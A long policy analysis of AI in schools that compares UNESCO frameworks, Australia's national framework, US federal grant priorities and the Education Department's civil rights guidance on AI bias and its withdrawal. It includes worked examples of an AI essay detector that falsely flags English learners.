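In 2024 UNESCO published two frameworks setting out what students and teachers should know about AI. The student framework has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, AI ethics, AI techniques and AI system design. Each area has three levels, from understanding to applying to creating, according to *UNESCO AI competence framework for pupils* from RPTU, a German university. The teacher framework has 15 competencies, including teaching methods and professional development. RPTU's *UNESCO AI competence framework for teachers* gives its date as 8 August 2024.

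These frameworks are more concrete than the 2023 guidance because a ministry can copy their competencies into a syllabus or a teacher-training course. They train people to catch AI tools' mistakes but don't make the tools more accurate, and this training works better for some pupils than for others. A fluent, confident 16-year-old may notice that an AI tutor has misstated the causes of a war, but an English learner reading about a country she has lived in for six months probably won't, and she may depend on the tutor more.

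*Languages matter*, UNESCO's guidance on multilingual education, followed on 21 February 2025. UNESCO wants children to learn in a language they fully understand, with particular attention to minoritised languages, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *New UNESCO report calls for multilingual education* (2025). The guidance contains principles for language policy, key actions, case studies and practical tools (University of Glasgow, *UNESCO guidelines 'Languages Matter' published*, 2025). Some 40% of people worldwide lack access to education in a language they speak and understand fluently, and the share reaches 90% in some low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the launch in a newsletter from the applied linguists' association AILA (2025).

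*Languages matter* is mainly about the language of teaching, and a ministry would have to work out for itself what follows for software. One fairly natural reading is that an AI tutor should explain new ideas in the pupil's own language. The ministry would then also know which languages to test. But these languages often have little text online, so a tutor is more likely to work badly in the languages where the case for one is strongest.

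In September 2025 UNESCO published *AI and the Future of Education*, a volume of essays by 21 invited contributors. They treat education as a relational and civic activity and criticise commercial interests for favouring speed and scale. The volume sets no requirements. UN DESA's *UNESCO’s Digital Learning Week 2025*, which covers the conference held that month, lists a call to design AI that reflects "local contexts, languages, and cultures". UNESCO had asked for something similar two years earlier.

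The 2026 texts are more practical. UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU published a charter of principles for governments that run public digital learning platforms, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU publish Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms*. UNICEF's education director, Pia Rebello Britto, called in the agency's announcement for online learning to extend the education system, not replace it.

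On 8 September 2026, a group of education ministers and their representatives adopted a statement at Digital Learning Week. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) gives the number of countries as 25, including Brazil, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Honduras. The Chinese newspaper report *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026) gives 23 and sets out the statement's eight priorities. One is to make inclusive and multilingual design a firm condition for developing and deploying AI in education. Another is to build governments' own capacity to evaluate, monitor and, when necessary, switch off AI systems.

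Making multilingual design a condition of deployment usefully goes beyond the 2023 guidance, because a ministry must then be ready to reject a product. Ministers also said they would try to work out the full cost of a system before adopting it, including local adaptation, exchange-rate risk and the cost of switching away from it. A country that pays for tutoring software in dollars and stores all its pupils' records in it may find it expensive to stop using it. But the statement is a political promise, and without a test for the multilingual condition, each ministry is free to decide that a product has met it.

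UNESCO also opened a global consultation that month, with responses due by 15 October. *Global consultation on education in the age of AI* (Downes, 2026) lists seven themes for the background papers, including age-appropriate AI, procurement and explainable AI. Neither accuracy nor language has its own theme, though a paper on procurement could cover both.

Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, complains in *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026) of a "dizzying number of indexes, frameworks and indicators" on AI. The complaint is fair, since a head teacher could read UNESCO's 2023 guidance and both of its competency frameworks without learning how many wrong answers from an AI tool are acceptable.

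### How many schools and countries have acted

UNESCO surveyed institutions in spring 2023, before it published the guidance. According to the news report *UNESCO urges governments to regulate generative AI in the classroom*, fewer than 10% of the more than 450 schools and universities surveyed had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. The share was roughly 13% among universities and 7% among schools.

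UNESCO sent the questionnaire through its own networks of schools and university chairs, so the respondents were not a random sample. But North reports the result as a share of all schools and universities. The true worldwide figure was quite possibly lower, because institutions that belong to a UNESCO network and answer its surveys are probably more interested in policy than most.

About 400 people in 90 countries replied to a later survey of UNESCO's university chairs and partner networks. UNESCO published the results in September 2025 under the headline that two-thirds of higher education institutions had guidance or were developing it. But only 19% of respondents reported a formal AI policy, while 42% said their institution was still working on a framework.

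The headline figures for uptake, under 10% in 2023 and two-thirds in 2025, are not directly comparable because the earlier one includes schools and leaves out unfinished work. The fairest comparison is probably between the 13% of universities with a policy or guidance in 2023 and the 19% with a formal policy in 2025. Even that is rough, because the questions differed and the later survey counted individuals, some of whom may work at the same university. Neither survey measured whether a policy covered languages or accuracy, or whether anyone followed it.

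The country counts date from 2023 or earlier, although two of them appear in 2024 publications. By 2022, only 15 countries had included AI learning objectives in their national curricula, a UNESCO figure that RPTU quotes from the 2024 student framework. North reported in September 2023 that only seven countries had AI training programmes for teachers. *Exploring Generative AI Policies in Higher Education* (2024) cites a 2023 UNESCO review in which about 20 countries had clearly defined AI ethics regulations, with implications for education, in their AI strategies.

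All three counts cover a period before the guidance could have had much effect, so they can serve as baselines but don't measure its success. More recently, UNESCO reported that it has supported 58 countries since 2024 with competency frameworks, curricula or training. This figure counts countries that received help, which could range from a two-day workshop to a rewritten national curriculum.

### Australia's national framework

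Australia has a national policy on generative AI in schools that closely resembles UNESCO's guidance. Its education ministers released a draft framework for consultation in mid-2023, before UNESCO published the guidance. Furze compared the two that September and found that UNESCO's policy advice matched the Australian draft. Ministers approved the final version in October 2023 for use from the 2024 school year. UNESCO's text could therefore have influenced only the last stage of drafting, and much of the similarity probably comes from ideas that were already circulating.

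The Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools has six principles and 25 guiding statements. Several of the statements correspond to UNESCO's requests: that schools test tools before using them, that tools be accessible to people with disabilities, and that members of the school community be able to question a tool's output and any decision based on it. The last would help the wrongly accused pupil in the earlier detector example more than anything in UNESCO's list for schools.

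The framework omits other parts of UNESCO's list, including the minimum age of 13 and the demand that providers train their models on indigenous languages. It addresses Indigenous Australians mainly through a statement on respecting their cultural and intellectual property, which protects their material from being taken but does not help make AI tutors available in languages such as Yolŋu Matha. UNESCO demands that providers explain their data and methods to public agencies, but the framework states only that vendors should help users broadly understand how the tools work and where they may be biased.

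None of the 25 statements is binding by itself. States and territories run Australia's public schools, and each decides how to apply the framework. The enforceable duties come mostly from existing privacy and discrimination law. Ministers set aside A$1 million for Education Services Australia, a company they jointly own, to develop expectations for AI products. State education departments can write those expectations into their contracts with vendors.

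Australia has since enacted a national age limit for social media. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

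## US federal policy on AI in schools: the 2025 order and the 2026 grant priority

The US Department of Education published three main guidance documents on AI in schools in 2023 and 2024. Its May 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, warned that AI could discriminate against groups of pupils and advised schools to keep people in charge of important decisions. A July 2024 guide for software developers asked companies to show evidence that their products worked, advance equity and protect civil rights. An October 2024 toolkit for school leaders covered civil rights, accessibility and access to technology.

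President Biden had called for the toolkit in a 2023 executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March 2025 the Department laid off the staff of the Office of Educational Technology, which had written all three documents. The new administration treats AI mainly as a subject for pupils and teachers to learn and a tool for them to use more.

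### The April 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 April 2025. The order gives instructions only to federal officials. It set up a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for pupils and teachers. It gave the Secretary of Education 90 days to issue guidance on spending federal grants on AI, and 120 days to take steps to favour AI in teacher-training grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later announced two Dear Colleague letters and a call for proposals to carry out parts of the order.

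The order also told agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits to produce online resources for teaching AI literacy. The task force had to work to get these resources ready for classrooms within 180 days of announcing the first partnerships. The order does not require anyone to check the resources for errors or produce them in a language other than English.

The order defines inclusion as ensuring that "every American has the opportunity to learn about AI". This is a reasonable goal, but it covers access to lessons about AI and not whether schools' AI tools treat pupils fairly, for example when grading their work. The order doesn't mention disability, English learners, bias or privacy. The word "equity" appears once, as a legal term, in the standard closing clause, which says the order creates no right enforceable against the government "at law or in equity".

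### The July 2025 letter

The U.S. Department of Education sent its Dear Colleague letter on 22 July 2025, the last of the 90 days. In its announcement, the Department said that schools could spend both formula and discretionary grants on AI. Formula grants go to states and districts in amounts set by a formula in federal law, while applicants compete for discretionary grants. The letter covers three main uses: teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers. Districts may use the grants to develop or buy AI-powered teaching materials, according to Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025).

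This reassurance had some practical value, because a district may have to repay federal money it spends on something the grant doesn't allow. But the letter did not change the statutes and regulations that AI spending must meet under each grant.

State agencies then passed the message on. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Federal Formula Grants and Ohio's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* lists Title III, the federal programme for English learners, among the grants that can support AI. An Ohio district could therefore argue for spending Title III money on an AI tutor that explains science in Arabic, as long as the tutor served the grant's purpose. North Dakota's *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education* adds that AI should support educators, not replace them.

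Dowd's *Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds to Improve Education Outcomes* lists the letter's five principles for responsible use: AI should be educator-led, ethical, accessible, transparent and explainable, and data-protective. K-12 Dive reported that "accessible" refers to people with disabilities, so a tutor that works well with a screen reader but only in English would satisfy that principle. Neither language nor accuracy is one of the five principles.

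On 20 August 2026 the Department sent another letter, on classroom technology in general, in which it came closer to asking for proof that tools work. According to EducationCounsel (2026), an education law and policy firm, the letter emphasises that technology in schools should have a clear educational purpose, evidence of effectiveness and regular evaluation. It gives states, districts, teachers and vendors shared responsibility for using technology safely. The letter is non-binding, and because four groups share responsibility, it is hard to say who is at fault if nobody evaluates a tool.

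### The text of the 2026 priority

The Department proposed a supplemental priority on AI on 21 July 2025, the day before it sent the letter. The aim, quoted by Langreo (2025), was to "promote the appropriate integration of AI into education". More than 300 parties commented. The final version appeared in the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) on 13 April 2026 and took effect on 13 May.

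The priority lists 22 options. Eleven are about teaching people to understand AI, such as offering computer science courses or training teachers. The other eleven are about using AI, for example to tutor pupils, cut paperwork or evaluate teachers. A project has to do only "one or more" of them. The Secretary can also include only some of the options in a grant competition, so applicants may never be offered some of those published in the Federal Register.

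There are separate options for gifted pupils, children with disabilities, and pupils who are below grade level or otherwise need extra help, but not for English learners. Many English learners could benefit under the option for pupils who need extra help, but applicants would have to make that connection themselves.

Commenters had asked for much more:

| Request | The Department's answer | Change to the text |
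|---|---|---|
| Mandatory bias testing | Ethical design matters, but existing law and the 2025 letter cover many of these issues | "Appropriate use" of AI became "appropriate and ethical use" |
| AI tools that include multilingual learners | Accessibility and universal design are important | New option on universal design for learning |
| Privacy and safety rules, parental consent | States and localities should decide | None |
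| Cybersecurity standards | Schools should have strong security | None |
| National standards for age-appropriate AI learning | Families and those closest to pupils should decide | "Age-appropriate" added to one option, plus a new option on teacher training |
| A framework for evaluating AI tools | The Department will consider evidence requirements in each competition | None |

### Bias testing

One commenter asked for mandatory, rigorous bias testing of AI models used in education. Another asked for documentation of data sources, limitations and biases wherever AI affects high-stakes decisions such as grading and placement. The Department replied that grantees must already obey federal education, disability and civil rights laws, so further documentation rules would be redundant.

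In this answer, the Department confuses a ban on discrimination with a requirement to test for it. A university could use a grant to try an automated essay grader on 5,000 pupils without comparing its marks for English learners and fluent speakers, and so would not discover any gap. The two existing rules that the Department cited by number would not require this comparison either, because they deal with copyright and federal access to records.

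The answer also became weaker three months later, on 24 July 2026, when the Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. That liability covered unequal results without intent, which a bias test is most likely to find.

### How English learners enter the text

Several commenters wanted the AI tools that these grants fund to be "accessible, bias-aware, and inclusive of multilingual learners", as well as of pupils with disabilities and communities with fewer resources. The Department answered that AI should be accessible and effective for all students, and discussed disability and universal design, but did not mention multilingual learners.

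It did add an option to "incorporate the principles of universal design for learning". The Council for Exceptional Children (2026), a special education association, also noted that this addition came from the public comments. English learners appear in the priority only in a footnote to that option. The footnote quotes the Higher Education Act's definition of universal design for learning, which says that it makes teaching more flexible and reduces barriers for all students, "including students with disabilities and students who are limited English proficient".

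An applicant could propose a maths tutor in Haitian Creole and cite the footnote to give reviewers a statutory reason to approve it. But the definition concerns teaching practice, not the language in which software works. Another applicant could meet the same option entirely in English, by offering narrated videos and letting pupils answer with drawings. Neither would have to report how well its tool worked for English learners. Most applicants can ignore this option and meet any of the other 21 that the competition offers.

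### Accuracy and the "Preventing Woke AI" order

The priority comes closest to addressing accuracy in its first option, on AI literacy, which includes teaching pupils "how to detect AI-generated disinformation or misinformation online". This skill is useful, but it makes pupils responsible for catching errors and is aimed at false material on the internet. An AI tutor that teaches a ten-year-old the wrong method for long division is a different problem, and the child would struggle to notice the error.

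Some opponents of the priority worried about untested products. One argued that the Department had no right to give children technology that nobody had diligently tested for safety and effectiveness. The Department replied that by finalising the priority it was "not directly providing students with AI technology". That is true, but grants can pay for the technology, and the Department decides which conditions to attach to them.

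The priority does make testing possible. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, had asked the Department to fund "testbeds", where teachers and researchers could try AI tools in real schools under controlled conditions. One of the 22 options is to build evidence on appropriate ways to integrate AI into education, and the Department said this could include pilots and demonstration projects. A pilot that measured a tutor's error rate in four languages would probably qualify, but it would have to compete with cheaper proposals that didn't measure error rates.

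Commenters wanted the Department's definition of AI literacy to cover ethics and the social effects of AI more fully. The Department added ethical reasoning, "critical social inquiry", interdisciplinary problem-solving and creativity, but rejected other additions as too cumbersome. To justify rejecting them, it cited the advice to "avoid over-prescription" in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025.

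That order covers the language models that federal agencies buy for themselves, and the quoted advice is about how much freedom to leave vendors, so neither bears directly on how to define AI literacy. One of the order's two principles is much closer to an accuracy rule than anything in the priority. Under it, models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The principle is too vague to count as an accuracy standard, and its politics are contested because the order's other principle is directed against diversity, equity and inclusion. Still, the Department could have adapted the truthfulness principle for AI tutors instead of using the order only as a reason to write less.

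### Privacy and age limits

Many commenters wanted schools to get parents' consent before using AI tools with children, and some wanted a right to opt out. They cited the 1998 children's online privacy law and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which protects pupils' school records. The Department said it would uphold existing privacy law but that states and localities could best decide how to ensure safety and communicate with families. It therefore "declines to enact requirements at the federal level".

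The Department gave nearly the same answer on age. Commenters wanted it to define what pupils should learn about AI at each stage of school, and some wanted national standards for teaching AI literacy. The Department refused to set any, but it accepted most of one commenter's draft wording, which became an option to train teachers in age-appropriate methods that consider "developmental readiness" and pupils' safety. UNESCO, by contrast, proposed 13 as a minimum age for independent conversations with a chatbot. The US priority sets no minimum age, so one grantee could start at 13 and another at six, and both could call their choice age-appropriate.

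### How the priority changes who wins a grant

The priority's effect depends on whether the Secretary makes it absolute (applicants must meet it), competitive (meeting it gives an advantage) or invitational (meeting it gives no advantage). A competitive priority usually adds points, though the Department can also use it to choose between applications of comparable merit.

The clearest example is a 2026 competition for training teachers and school leaders, described in the U.S. Department of Education's *Supporting Effective Educator Development (SEED)* (2026). Reviewers give each application up to 100 points on ordinary criteria such as project design and management. They can add up to 5 points for AI, up to 5 for apprenticeships, and exactly 10 if a governor or the state's top education official endorses the project.

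Suppose three universities apply, none of them offers apprenticeships, and there is money for one grant:

| | Ordinary criteria | State endorsement | AI points | SEED total | If AI were invitational | If AI were absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | Excluded |
| University B | 85 | 0 | 4 | 89 | 85 | 85 |
| University C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | Excluded |

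Under the actual rules, B's AI training puts it ahead of A, which has the better project on ordinary criteria. C ranks first despite having the weakest project, because a governor's signature counts for twice as much as the best possible AI plan. If the AI priority were invitational, C would still win and B would drop to last. If it were absolute, B would win because the Department would not consider the other two. The ranking could still change, because the Secretary may also consider other information, including how an applicant performed under earlier grants.

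To earn the AI points, an applicant must train educators to integrate the fundamentals of AI into their own subjects, which is one of the 22 options. SEED does not use the option on universal design for learning. The suggested scoring guide for reviewers gives point ranges for "limited", "adequate" and "exceptional" work on each part of the ordinary criteria, but does not cover the AI points. One reviewer could reasonably give University B's plan two points and another five, and in this example that difference decides whether B beats A.

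The Department requires at least moderate evidence for teacher-training projects in the same competition, which means a well-designed study that compares participants with a similar group. But an applicant can earn all five AI points without citing any study. None of SEED's seven performance measures, which include gains in literacy and mathematics, is about AI.

The five questions have firmer answers under SEED than under the priority alone. Universities and nonprofits that win SEED grants must carry out their projects and report on the performance measures, and the Department checks the reports. A grantee that performs badly can lose the chance of a two-year renewal, and poor or missing reports can count against it in later competitions. Grantees also sign assurances that they will obey civil rights law. None of these consequences depends on whether an AI tool is correct or works for an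 English learner.

### The competitions and the money

SEED had an estimated $90 million for 25 to 30 grants, with projects due to start on 1 October 2026. An applicant that didn't address AI would forgo five points but could still win a grant, so this is not strictly AI funding.

The Department made its larger commitment to AI before the priority was final. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Education's *Applications for New Awards; Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2025) opened a competition for colleges and universities, with $50 million planned for AI under two absolute priorities. Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* reported that $25 million was for the first of these, on improving students' results.

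Under that first priority, applicants could teach AI literacy, including how to detect disinformation. They could also work with states and districts on AI tutoring, personalised learning or school administration. The second covered teacher preparation, computer science courses and AI credentials in rural areas. The permitted uses include services for students with disabilities, but English learners don't appear in either priority.

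The public had until 20 August 2025 to comment on the proposed supplemental priority, and the Department responded in April 2026. Between those dates, it put much of the proposed wording into the university competition as absolute priorities, using a legal exemption that let it skip public comment on them. Applicants had three weeks to apply. The Department had therefore already run a competition for tens of millions of dollars without requiring bias testing before it explained why it would not require such testing.

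The U.S. Department of Education announced awards of $169 million from that fund. The total covers the competition's four themes: AI, campus debate, college accreditation and short job-training courses. AI's planned share was about 30%. Eighteen of the winners were community colleges or two-year college systems, according to Community College Daily's *New FIPSE awards to community colleges*.

Other competitions did not use the AI priority even where it seemed to fit. One of its options is specifically about gifted pupils, but the 2026 competition for gifted education, with an estimated $9 million, gave its extra points for mathematics (U.S. Department of Education, *Jacob K. Javits Gifted and Talented Students Education Program*, 2026).

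The 2026 grants for training teachers of English learners were an obvious opportunity to study whether AI helps these pupils. PolicyRisk's *Education Department Offers Grants for English Teacher Training* lists the competition's priorities, which include literacy, state involvement and a framework for measuring teaching practice, but not AI. The Department funded 12 projects, all with letters of endorsement from state leaders (Najarro, 2026, *After Layoffs and Cuts, Ed. Dept. Funds New English Learner Teacher Grants*). *What 'Returning Ed. to the States' Looks Like* (Riser-Kositsky, 2026) describes applicants asking state leaders for such letters. The priority on returning education to the states has probably changed applicants' behaviour more than the priority on AI has.

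### Proposed changes to the grant rules

A grant condition applies only while the grant lasts. According to Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, the Department has recently cancelled existing grants less often, but its newer procedures lead to fewer new grants and less stability for recipients.

Modan (2026) reported in *Education Department proposal would make it easier to end grants* that the Department proposed rules in August 2026 that would let it end grants "for convenience". EducationCounsel explains that the Department could do this regardless of the grantee's performance. The rules would probably make careful testing of AI harder. For example, a three-year study of an AI tutor's effects on Spanish and Vietnamese speakers could end after the first year, before the researchers had enough pupils to compare. A district that only wanted to buy software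 would lose less if its grant ended early.

The proposal would also require states and districts that receive formula grants to comply with all of the President's executive orders, as winners of competitive grants already must. EducationCounsel objects that executive orders lack the force of law and that courts have found some of them unlawful. It would also be hard to know how to comply with an order such as 14277, which assigns tasks to federal officials but none to schools.

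The White House budget office has proposed an overhaul of grant rules for the whole government. It would add restrictions on grant-funded work that conflicts with the administration's policies and give political appointees new powers over grants (Lieberman, 2026, *Big Changes to Federal Grants Are Coming*). The proposal drew almost half a million public comments. A temporary funding law signed on 2 September bars the office from issuing a final version before 11 December 2026.

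### The argument over leaving it to the states

There is a serious case for the Department's deference to states and families. Federal law limits federal control over what schools teach, and national standards for AI literacy would come close to a national curriculum. Local officials also know their pupils. St Paul needs tools that work in Hmong and Miami needs tools that work in Haitian Creole, so a national list of required languages would suit neither very well. Federal policy on AI has also been unstable. The Department's civil rights guidance on AI bias was withdrawn after about two years, while a state rule can survive a change of President.

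The case is much weaker for testing. A tutor's error rate in Vietnamese is about the same in Texas as in Oregon if both use the same version, so there is little local knowledge to defer to. If a test has 200 questions in each of five languages and a bilingual teacher needs two minutes to mark each answer, marking it takes about 33 hours. If 2,000 districts buy the tutor and each runs the test, they spend about 67,000 hours to learn roughly the same thing. Most districts presumably won't run it, and the smallest may have nobody who can read the answers.

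Deference also explains less than the Department claims, because applying for a grant is voluntary. Bailey calls the priority the clearest signal of where the Department wants to steer money for innovation, and grant conditions are a way to steer money. The Department already requires SEED applicants to cite research on their literacy or mathematics projects, and this is not regarded as federal control of reading lessons. It could similarly have required grantees that use an AI tutor to publish its error rate in each language their pupils use. Grantees would still have chosen the tutor and the content of the lessons.

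## US civil rights guidance on AI bias and its withdrawal

In April 2026, the US Department of Education declined to require bias testing from grantees, saying that they already had to obey civil rights law. For pupils still learning English, the most important of those laws is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans national-origin discrimination. Title VI covers nearly every public school and most colleges because they take federal money. It applies to the district or university, not to the company that sells it software.

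Anyone can file a Title VI complaint with OCR, without a lawyer or a fee. If the alleged facts could amount to a violation, OCR opens an investigation. When it finds a problem, it usually negotiates an agreement in which the school promises specific changes. It can also move to cut off federal funds, but almost never does.

Until July 2026, OCR could act against both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The ban on disparate impact came from regulations, not from the statute. According to Walsh and Sawchuk's *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (2026), those regulations had referred to discriminatory "effect" since 1964.

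### OCR's 21 examples

The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains how these laws apply to AI. OCR released it on 19 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (LCW's *U.S. Department of Education Office for Civil Rights Releases Guidance* (2025)). K-12 Dive described it as the office's first resource on the subject. OCR revised it in January 2025 after a federal court struck down new sex discrimination rules that two of its examples had relied on.

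OCR stated plainly that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law" and create no new legal standards. The document consists mainly of 21 invented situations, each with a legal theory. Some fall under Title IX, which bars sex discrimination in federally funded education, and others under Section 504, a disability law:

| Examples | Legal theory | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Title VI: English learners must be able to take part equally in ordinary lessons | A detector wrongly flags two English learners; a school relies on software to teach English, with no trained teacher |
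| 3 | Title VI: schools must communicate meaningfully with LEP parents | Translation apps produce incoherent messages |
| 4 | Title VI: hostile environment | Facial recognition repeatedly mistakes Black pupils for people on a watch list |
| 5–6 | Title VI: different treatment | Software predicts who will misbehave or drop out |
| 7–8 | Title IX: harassment | Pupils send explicit AI-written messages and post fake nude images |
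| 9–11 | Title IX: different treatment | Software for timetables, admissions and security disadvantages some pupils by sex |
| 12 | Title IX: equal athletic opportunity | A scheduling tool gives the boys' team better slots |
| 13–18 | Section 504 | Exam software treats a student's involuntary eye movements as cheating, among other cases |
| 19–21 | Several laws at once | A screening app mistakes English learners for pupils with speech disorders, among other cases |

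In the first example, a teacher runs a class's book reports through a free online AI detector that makes few errors on native speakers' essays but many on non-native speakers'. The detector flags the reports of the only two English learners in the class, although both students wrote their own work. The teacher fails them and reports them for dishonesty. A parent appeals, but the principal accepts the detector's result.

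OCR argued that these two pupils might no longer be able to "participate equally and meaningfully" in ordinary lessons. It did not argue that unequal error rates were unlawful in themselves, or use the term "disparate impact" anywhere in the document. This may have been deliberate, since the first Trump administration had withdrawn a 2014 letter on disparate impact in school discipline and the Biden administration never restored it.

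Avoiding the term "disparate impact" weakened some of the examples. For examples 5 and 6, OCR used a three-step test: whether the school treated similar pupils of different races differently, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether that reason was a pretext. In example 6, the software that predicts dropping out uses minority-group membership as an input, so the different treatment is built in. In example 5, the software never receives a pupil's race. It predicts misconduct from old discipline records, and Black pupils get high scores because the school used to punish them more harshly. The school could plausibly reply that it applied one formula to everybody, so a disparate-impact theory would have suited those facts much better.

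In 17 of the 21 examples, someone at the school or college learns of the problem but doesn't fix it. One college dean has "full faith in the software", and an athletic director doesn't know how to change the schedule. Districts could still learn from these examples by naming a person who can overrule each tool and answering every complaint in writing.

The document is less useful as a guide to accuracy. OCR described the detector's error rate as "low" for one group and "high" for the other but gave no numbers, so a district with error rates of 2% and 5% could not tell whether its own detector matched the example. The examples also describe only facts that would give OCR reason to investigate, and none is a finding that a school broke the law.

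### A detector and 1,000 honest essays

If the detector at the same school of 900 fluent writers and 100 English learners, all of whom write their own essays, still wrongly flagged 2% of the fluent writers' essays but flagged 20% of the English learners' essays instead of 10%, there would be 18 false accusations against fluent writers and 20 against English learners. The English learners, a tenth of the writers, would receive 53% of the false accusations.

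A flag is also much weaker evidence against an English learner. Add 100 essays that a chatbot wrote, 90 of them handed in by fluent writers and 10 by English learners, and suppose the detector catches 80% in each group:

| | Flagged and machine-written | Flagged but honest | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| English learners | 8 | 20 | 29% |

If a teacher trusts every flag, most of her accusations against fluent writers will be correct, but most of those against English learners will be wrong.

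Repeated use increases the risk of a false flag. If the errors were independent, an honest English learner handing in ten essays a year would have an 89% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 18% for a fluent classmate. In practice the errors probably cluster on pupils with a plain style, so fewer pupils would face an accusation, but some would face one repeatedly.

A false-flag rate of 20% was plausible for early detectors. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, and all seven unanimously flagged about a fifth. They made few mistakes on the eighth-graders' essays.

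Many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, but so does writing by people with a small English vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

The sample was small and the detectors date from early 2023, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about current products. Later results are more mixed. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial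 product made almost no errors on longer passages, while the open-source one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. However, they tested the detectors on texts such as news articles and product reviews, not homework by English learners.

The bias therefore seems to depend on the product, and a good result for one detector does not transfer to another. A district can check its own detector fairly cheaply by running 100 essays that English learners wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, since these are almost certainly human work. The detector would flag about 20 of them at an error rate of 20%, and about two at 2%.

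### The complaint under the old regulations

If the mother of one of the 20 falsely accused English learners complained to OCR, she would have the school's figures but no evidence that anyone meant to harm her son.

Under the old regulations, OCR could have started with the fact that English learners faced a false-accusation rate ten times as high. The school would then have had to show that its policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available, as Nixon Peabody explains. Preventing cheating is a legitimate aim, but the school probably could not have shown the latter, because it could have required a second piece of evidence, such as earlier drafts or a short conversation about the essay, before accusing anyone. The result would most likely have been an agreement to clear the boy's record and stop treating a flag as proof.

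She could not have taken that argument to court herself, because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Martha Sandoval, a Spanish speaker, had challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. Federal agencies could still enforce the regulations administratively, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, so a parent whose case rested on unequal results depended on OCR.

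OCR probably became unwilling to act before it lost the legal power to do so. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed both the order on AI education and Executive Order 14281, which made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for agencies. In December, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed such provisions from its own Title VI regulations. The Education Department's regulations would still have supported a complaint about the detector in early 2026, but OCR would have been unlikely to use them.

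### The same complaint after 24 July 2026

The Education Department's new rule removed the ban on neutral policies with discriminatory effects and a duty to take affirmative steps to overcome the effects of past discrimination. Nixon Peabody writes that if a complaint doesn't allege intent, OCR "now lacks a regulatory basis to pursue it under Title VI".

The mother's complaint now fails at the first step of OCR's test for different treatment, because the school ran the same detector on every essay. Small changes to the facts would rescue it:

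| What the school did | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one detector on every essay, unaware of the gap | Disparate impact | No case based on unequal results |
| Kept the detector after learning of the gap | Disparate impact, with stronger facts | Weak without other evidence of intent |
| Checked only English learners' essays | Probably different treatment | Probably different treatment |
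| Believed fluent pupils' denials but not English learners' | Probably different treatment | Probably different treatment |
| Ignored classmates who harassed flagged pupils over their origins | Hostile environment | Hostile environment |

The different-treatment cases are only probable, because a school could say it singled pupils out for their English rather than their national origin.

A school that knows about the gap is the hardest case. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. Under that test, a principal who sees the figures and keeps the detector to save time has probably not discriminated intentionally. Most harm from AI in schools is likely to happen this way, since few principals would buy a detector in order to hurt English learners, but many might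 keep using one after learning that it does.

OCR might still be able to use its original theory, that the falsely accused pupils cannot take part equally in lessons. This theory comes from Lau v. Nichols (1974), in which the Supreme Court required San Francisco to help pupils who did not speak English. But the Court relied partly on a federal regulation against discriminatory effects, so the July rule weakens this theory too. In October, Modan (2026) reported in *Trump administration* that the administration has also described protections for English learners and other minorities as "not enforceable".

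### The Department's reasons

The U.S. Department of Education gave several reasons for the rule, including the original meaning of Title VI, constitutional concerns and lower compliance costs. It said these reasons supported the change "separately and cumulatively". This wording may matter in court, because a judge who rejects one reason could still uphold the rule on another.

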